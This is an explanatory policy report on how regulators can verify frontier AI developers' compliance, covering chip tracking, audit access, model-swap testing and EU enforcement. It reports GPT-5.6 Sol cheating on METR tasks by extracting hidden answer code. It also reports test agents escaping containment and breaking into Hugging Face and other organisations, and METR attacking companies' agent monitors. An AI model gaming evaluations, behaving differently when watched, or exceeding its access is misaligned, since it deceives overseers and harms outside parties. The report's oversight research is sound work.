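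Authorities cannot tell from a developer's hardware whether it has safeguards in place. A training run uses the same electricity whether or not the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities or protected its weights from theft. The developer in the last section saves $5 million by skipping the risk assessments in its framework. An agency could watch its data centre all year and still have almost no chance of finding the violation. Compute records are much more useful for finding a large developer that never registered, because the agency can learn from them that somebody is operating at that scale and where to send an inspector.

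### Linking chips to declared training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to find out what the chips had been used for. Firmware, the control software built into each chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove that the run had produced those weights. An inspector could later retrieve a snapshot and check that it belonged to a declared run, while the developer kept its models and data confidential. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips, since the scheme would otherwise cover only the chips that developers admitted to having.

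As of late 2026, some of the hardware exists, but no complete system does. Nvidia's H100 has a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that protects code and data even from the chip's owner. In principle, it could produce a signed record of what the chip ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this use still needs research and development, and warns that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing.

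Sensors outside the chip have reached the prototype stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. A statistical model was trained on permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in several ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds. It improved on two earlier classifiers that Kimpson reviews, which were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but caught as little as 43% of some disguised training.

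These results come from one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had such a sensor with the same alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine signals from many chips. Kimpson also found that the check fails if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or corrupted, and sometimes fails without warning.

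Other ideas are further from use. A cryptographic proof would let a developer show that it had run a particular computation without revealing the model, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must still solve to make such proofs practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. This method isn't designed to find undeclared hardware, a task that Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part of the problem. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most attention had gone to monitoring known sites.

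Most of this research is designed for a future treaty that limits or forbids large training runs, but current American and European laws do neither. A regulator that already knows a company is training a model, and wants to find out whether the company did its safety tests, would learn little from a sensor that proves the training is happening.

### The record of American chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. To enforce these rules, officials need to know where a chip is and who has it. This should be easier than finding out what the chip computes, but the results so far have been poor.

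The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That total is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model.

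Epoch began with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. It then had to assume what share of smuggling is detected, and used a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. So nobody has measured the detection rate, even for chips, which are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

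Trade statistics provide a separate way to detect chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though errors in customs data could explain some of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips to likely Chinese users through Chinese government records, trade data and company data. Outsiders without legal powers can therefore learn a lot about where restricted chips go, but usually only after the chips have arrived.

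Prosecutors have brought large cases, also after long delays. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that he pleaded not guilty. On 1 October 2026, they announced the arrest of a Californian company owner who allegedly shipped $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. A month earlier, Taiwan had indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged in four American cases since November 2025, two of whom have pleaded guilty.

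BIS has few people for this work. It employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState that relays reporting by The Atlantic. The agency has asked Congress for 290 more. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the agency carried out 1,840 checks on buyers and uses of American goods in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. The checks covered all controlled goods, not just chips. Officers posted abroad did 88% of them. If those officers are the dozen agents, each did about 135 checks a year, or more than one every two working days.

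Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, again for all goods. A few large cases can produce such a jump, so it does not necessarily mean that enforcement became more widespread. One $95 million penalty against the design-software company Cadence made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties.

Former officials describe a different problem, in which the agency had evidence and didn't act on it. Four spoke anonymously for CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. One said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had arrived, but their superiors did nothing. Commerce added no one to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face stricter licensing, for more than a year after 9 October 2025. The department says it began investigating Megaspeed,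 a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. It didn't add Megaspeed to the list until 23 November 2026. Three days earlier, Commerce's inspector general had opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

The rules kept changing while officials tried to enforce them. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration said that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced a major smuggling case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule implementing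 this decision could permit exports of up to a million chips. That is more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

One proposed remedy is to make chips report their location. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Officers who visit sites now do much of the checking, along with Nvidia, which says it tracks its chips even on the second-hand market, according to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. BIS could use a location check to learn that a chip had left Malaysia, but its staff would still have to decide to act.

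This record comes from cases that are harder to detect than most frontier developers would be. Smugglers move small batches of chips across borders and try to stay hidden, while OpenAI and Anthropic announce their largest data centres in press releases. The export cases are better evidence of how well an authority could find a developer, especially a small one, that chose to operate without registering.

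### Compute, uranium and factory smoke

People who propose controls on AI often compare compute with nuclear material, which inspectors have monitored under international agreements for decades. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model. Factory emissions are another useful comparison, since environmental agencies have long experience measuring what companies would prefer not to disclose.

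| | AI compute | Nuclear material | Factory emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Buildings, cooling and power at large sites | Radiation; enrichment and reprocessing plants | The pollutant itself, in the chimney and downwind |
| Suppliers | One to three firms at several steps | A small number of states and companies | Thousands of plants with no common supplier |
| Measurability | Outsiders can estimate chips; the developer counts operations | Inspectors can weigh and sample it | Sensors can measure tonnes released |
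| Dual use | The same chip serves harmless and dangerous work | The same plants can make fuel or weapons material | Usually an unwanted by-product |

Compute's physical size makes it easier to find than uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, which would fit in a suitcase, while a frontier training run needs a building the size of a factory. New AI chips also come from fewer suppliers than uranium does, and old ones become outdated within a few years, so a government that controls new sales gradually gains control of the whole stock.

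Even a regulator that measures compute perfectly has to guess how dangerous the resulting model is. A chip that has trained a dangerous model is physically the same as one that has translated emails. Uranium is easier to monitor because it carries evidence of how it has been processed. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 3% to 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%, so a sample can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond reactor levels. Emissions are easier still, because an agency can measure the pollutant that causes the harm.

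### Better algorithms, later training and scattered chips

Three trends could make compute a weaker signal. The first is that *algorithms improve*, so developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Suppose the amount halves every year. A model that takes a month to train on 100,000 H100s today would need only 6,250 in four years, too few for satellites to reliably find the site. A regulator could lower its threshold, but it would then have to watch many more companies and much smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while tracking new chips from the factory should remain possible for longer.

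The second is *compute spent after the initial training*. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that improving a trained model typically took much less compute than training it. The American state laws count the compute used for such improvements, but outsiders would struggle to recognise it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so much of the work may look like serving customers to an outsider. A developer can also let a finished model run for longer on each question, which may improve its answers without adding to the training total. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, only two have separate rules for changes made after training.

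The third is *dispersed hardware*. Developers have usually put their chips close together because the chips must exchange data constantly during training. Methods that need less communication would let developers spread a run over several smaller sites, or even use consumer graphics cards, which most proposals don't cover. The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order applied to clusters in a single data centre, so it could have missed such a run. Authorities would then depend more on sales and cloud records, which show who controls the chips even when no single site is large enough to notice.

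So far, the leading developers are becoming easier to see from space as their data centres grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meanwhile, improvements in algorithms and hardware are making it harder to detect the companies that follow a few years behind.

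## What authorities can see of model development

Satellite images and sales records can show that a developer has enough chips to train a frontier model. Outsiders have to query the model or get access to the company to learn what went into the model, what it can do and whether anyone tested it.

### From data to updates

Outsiders can see a small part of data collection because developers copy much of their training text from public websites. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a record of the company's disclosures, Anthropic states that website owners can easily tell when its crawler, the program that copies pages, has visited. OpenAI publishes its crawler's internet addresses, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, so site owners can look for them in their server logs. But a visit doesn't prove that the page was used for training. Anthropic also licenses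 data, uses human annotators and generates some data itself, and outsiders have only the company's statements about these sources.

| Stage | What an outsider can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Crawler visits, in a website's own logs | What the developer kept, bought or generated |
| Training | An upper limit on compute, from hardware records | Operations used, methods, abandoned runs |
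| Later tuning | Changes in the answers of a public model | The purpose of the tuning and the data behind it |
| Testing | Published tests, by repeating them after release | Tests of unreleased versions, and any results it omitted |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Who uses the model, for what, and what went wrong |
| Release | The model's answers | How well the developer protects the weights |
| Updates | Whether answers differ from an earlier sample | What changed and why |

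Outsiders can examine a model most easily after release, when anyone with an account can query it. Internal use is the least visible to them. It may begin well before release, and developers disclose it unevenly.

### Questions, weights and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. *White-box access* covers the weights and everything the model computes from them, and lets the auditor train the model further. *Outside-the-box access* covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

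An auditor with black-box access, who can question a model but not inspect it, can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but can't rule out faults that the questions missed. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions turn up no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar questions is below 0.1%. A service that answers 100 million such questions a day could still fail almost 100,000 times a day. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. This matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

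An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a question push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the developer suppressed but didn't remove. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Looking inside the model may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if nobody can tell from the model's internal state whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to flatter the user's political views. The methods for reading internal states are still unreliable, though.

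Documents and staff can show why a developer made its choices and what it did when its own tests found a problem. The Illinois audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks depends mostly on this kind of evidence, because a model's weights contain no record of who approved a release or which tests were skipped.

Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and didn't compare audits of one model at different levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from wider access. But their main claim hardly depends on experiments, since an auditor with the weights can do everything that one who can only query the model can do, and more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that it works on any kind of system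 and carries less risk than deeper access.

The main objection to deeper access is that weights or trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. They mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors, who routinely handle confidential records.

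The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change. These levels are only a proposal, so a developer can still argue that any of them is appropriate.

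### What developers allowed in 2025 and 2026

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as final candidates for launch. Assessors often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

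Government testers get access by agreement with the company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. The center later found two security flaws in the released version. By combining these with another attack, its experts could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI volunteered for this test, and a less cooperative company could have declined.

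METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has had some of the deepest access. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in October 2025, METR received the unredacted version, a draft internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR read the reasoning that their internal models write out before answering. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

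This access let METR make criticisms that outsiders would have struggled to support. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the evidence didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

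A test shortly before release reveals much less about a model's development. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. Their confidentiality agreement let OpenAI block any conclusion based on private information (METR, 2026). METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also wrote that such a test cannot establish whether training is teaching models to hide misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

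In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

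OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November 2026, is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the programme's four assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

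Access to staff is the weakest part of what outside assessors get. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessor Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

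In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator TheZvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The programme therefore gives Illinois auditors little practice at making that check, which they will have to do from 2028.

### Testing whether the public model is the audited one

An audit is of limited use if the developer then serves the public a different model. An auditor can look for a switch by asking the audited model and the public one the same questions many times. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. Language models answer partly at random, so the test compares the overall pattern of answers rather than single answers.

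The auditor collects a reference sample from the examined model and a second sample from the public service. For any two answers to the same question, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

D = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the public sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

If the two models are the same, answers match equally well within and between the samples, and D is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 9 between them, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and recalculate D each time. If the real D is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the models differ, with a 5% risk of accusing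 an honest provider.

Gao and colleagues asked each model 25 questions and collected an average of 10 answers to each, or 250 in total. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between unrelated models. But it detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, the kind a provider that wants to cut costs has most reason to make, only 75% of the time.

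They also tested 31 commercial services, run by nine providers, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, this time with a 1% false-alarm rate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services failed, compared with the 0.3 or so expected by chance if all 31 had served the original models. Liang co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, which passed every test, as the paper discloses. A failure doesn't prove fraud, since a software error can also change a model's answers. These firms were also hosting another company's model, so the result is weak evidence about whether frontier developers swap their own.

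Resellers have given more cause for suspicion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial services that claimed to resell well-known models. On two sets of questions, the models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the questions the auditor asked.

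A partial swap is harder to catch. If a provider sends a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model and handles the rest honestly, D shrinks with ρ² because it is a squared distance. At ρ = 10%, D is 1% of its value for a complete swap, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers for the same chance of detection, or about 25,000 instead of 250. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case and also allows for honest differences in how providers run a model. It accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for any honest service. If a regulator ran such a test every month, the chance of accusing an honest developer at least once a year could be as high as 72%, so a failed test is better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for a fine.

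The test is easier for Llama than for a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because anyone can download Llama's weights and produce a reference sample. For a closed model, the auditor must save answers during the examination. The examined version may also differ from the public one for good reasons. Some cybersecurity evaluations, for instance, use lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor who wants to check the public service later would also need a sample from the version with normal safeguards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a sound test must still work when the provider takes countermeasures, such as preparing a special version for examiners. Even an unchanged model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, according to research by Apollo and OpenAI reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers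 to assess AI safety*.

### How fast an audit result ages

METR measures progress by a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) between yearly audits. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold, so a developer whose best model had a two-hour horizon at one audit would have a model with a sixteen-hour horizon at the next.

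The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Over a year, the first rate would mean seventeenfold growth and the second a little over threefold. These estimates aren't independent, since the UK institute's estimate also uses METR's measurements.

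METR's tests no longer measure the best models well. Most of its tasks are too short, and METR regards results above 16 hours as unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if those attempts were discarded (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The eightfold growth is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody can say with confidence whether the pace has held since.

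The growth also occurs across successive frontier models rather than within any one model. A model that an auditor examined in January can do roughly the same things in December, unless somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. The audit goes out of date because the developer has moved on to other models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. An auditor who examined o3 and returned a year later would have missed at least two newer models.

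Reviews also take time. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Over two to three months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by 40% to 70%. An auditor's findings about procedures, such as whether managers sign off on each release, should stay accurate for longer than findings about capabilities. But a safeguard that was strong enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's, even if staff apply it perfectly.

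### Aircraft, medicines and banks

Other regulators have dealt with complicated products and secretive companies for decades, under conditions that differ from AI in several ways.

| | Frontier models | Aircraft | Medicines | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the licensed object stay fixed? | No; developers retune and replace models | Mostly; major design changes need approval | Mostly; major changes to formula or production need approval | No; loans and trades change daily |
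| Accepted tests? | Few, and results depend on the method | Structural and flight tests | Clinical trials in stages | Capital ratios and stress tests |
| Standard records? | No; each developer writes its own framework | Design and maintenance records | Trial and manufacturing records | Accounts under common rules |
| Resident inspectors? | A few evaluators, by invitation | Some, at large factories | Rarely; inspectors visit | Yes, at the largest banks |

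Aircraft and medicine regulators can approve a design once and then check that the factory keeps to it. A frontier model may be out of date before a comparable approval process has finished. Tests for frontier models are also far less settled than those for aircraft and medicines. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon, for example, varied 24-fold depending on the scoring rule.

Banks are the closest comparison to AI developers, because their business changes constantly and supervisors watch the firm instead of approving each loan. Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners have a legal right to see records and answer to a public authority, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects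 in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Illinois will examine developers' conduct, as bank supervisors do, but its auditor has to come only once a year.

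## Regulators and auditors: staff, powers and independence

A violation visible to an authority still goes unpunished if nobody there understands it or has the power to act on it. Governments can hire their own inspectors or rely on private auditors, whom the developer usually pays. By early December 2026, the European Union had wide legal powers over frontier developers but had used only the mildest, the written request for information. California's main law had been in force for less than a year, and those of New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

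### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the number above 140 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. More than 40 of the staff work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

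Many of the others do work unrelated to enforcement. Four of the office's six units deal with robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes and AI in health, and one of its tasks is to help European businesses adopt AI. An agency that both enforces rules and promotes adoption might go easy on companies it hopes will grow. This conflict is probably mild for frontier models, because the developers the office has questioned most closely are American.

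Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its upcoming enforcement work. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the office's safety unit, although lawyers in other units also do some of the supervision.

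The office gets further expertise from outside. The European Commission has recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. They can warn the office about systemic risks and advise it on evaluating models. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying AI systems, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission has invited bids for technical help, including testing AI agents.

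Some of these experts have ties to the companies the office supervises. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, is a founder of Apollo Research, the evaluator with six people working inside OpenAI. He serves in a personal capacity, and members publish declarations of interest. But few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working with a developer.

Before August 2026, the office could not force a developer to give it access to a model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Pisonero Hernández reports.

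### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date can't be right for the first letters, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know when the letters arrived.

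Model providers had to answer the letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". The AI Act's rule for general-purpose models doesn't distinguish between simple and formal requests. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that ignores a request risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. In EU competition law, by contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI systems under the AI Act.

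Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One was sent to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other was sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law. The spokesman quoted by Borak seems to have used the figure of 30 for all the requests together, so the total number of recipients is uncertain.

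The office needs little expertise to notice that a company hasn't published a required document, and it could compile most of its list of 30 by looking at websites. A missing summary isn't always a violation, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. The office does need technical staff to judge whether answers to the security questions are true or adequate.

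The office soon had a specific reason to ask about security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

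In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the office judged documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin's own outlet had not verified the report. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission would not say for weeks whether the two companies were among the recipients. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

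In remarks made in Lisbon and published on 9 November, Virkkunen confirmed that the two companies were OpenAI and Anthropic. She said that they had answered the first request and that the office had sent them further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe. The Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press.

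The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, people familiar with the matter said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. More than three months after the first letters, the Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

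The delay may partly reflect a legal problem. The AI Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the office won't apply the rules to testing itself, but the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court rejected both arguments, the office would have little power over tests inside a company, even those that harmed somebody outside it.

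### From a request to a fine

The Commission set out how it would use its powers in an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) and the AI Act itself give it the following steps:

1. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and then send a request for information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, including everything that the provider's employees can reach.
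3. The Commission may order the provider to correct a problem, or restrict the model's availability in the EU. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, it can block a model temporarily before it opens formal proceedings.
4. To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.
5. The Commission may then fine the provider. It has five years from the end of the conduct to do so, and investigative steps interrupt that period.

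The steps needn't follow this order. For example, the Commission can evaluate a model before it opens proceedings, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider's information turns out to be false.

On paper, the second step allows deeper access than Anthropic gave METR, whose six staff cannot see the model's architecture. The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging of what the examiners do. According to Mondaq, the office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people for products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot.

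None of this had led to a penalty by early December 2026, KultureGeek reports, and the Commission said it had only requested information. That isn't surprising four months after its powers began, since it needs evidence before it can fine anyone. But developers don't yet know how often the Commission will demand a model's weights or how large its fines will be. They can only guess at the detection probability and expected penalty that they are supposed to weigh against the cost of compliance.

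Fear of American trade retaliation may lead the European Commission to accept promises from a developer when it could impose a fine. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the planned proceedings could raise tensions further.

### State and federal agencies in the United States

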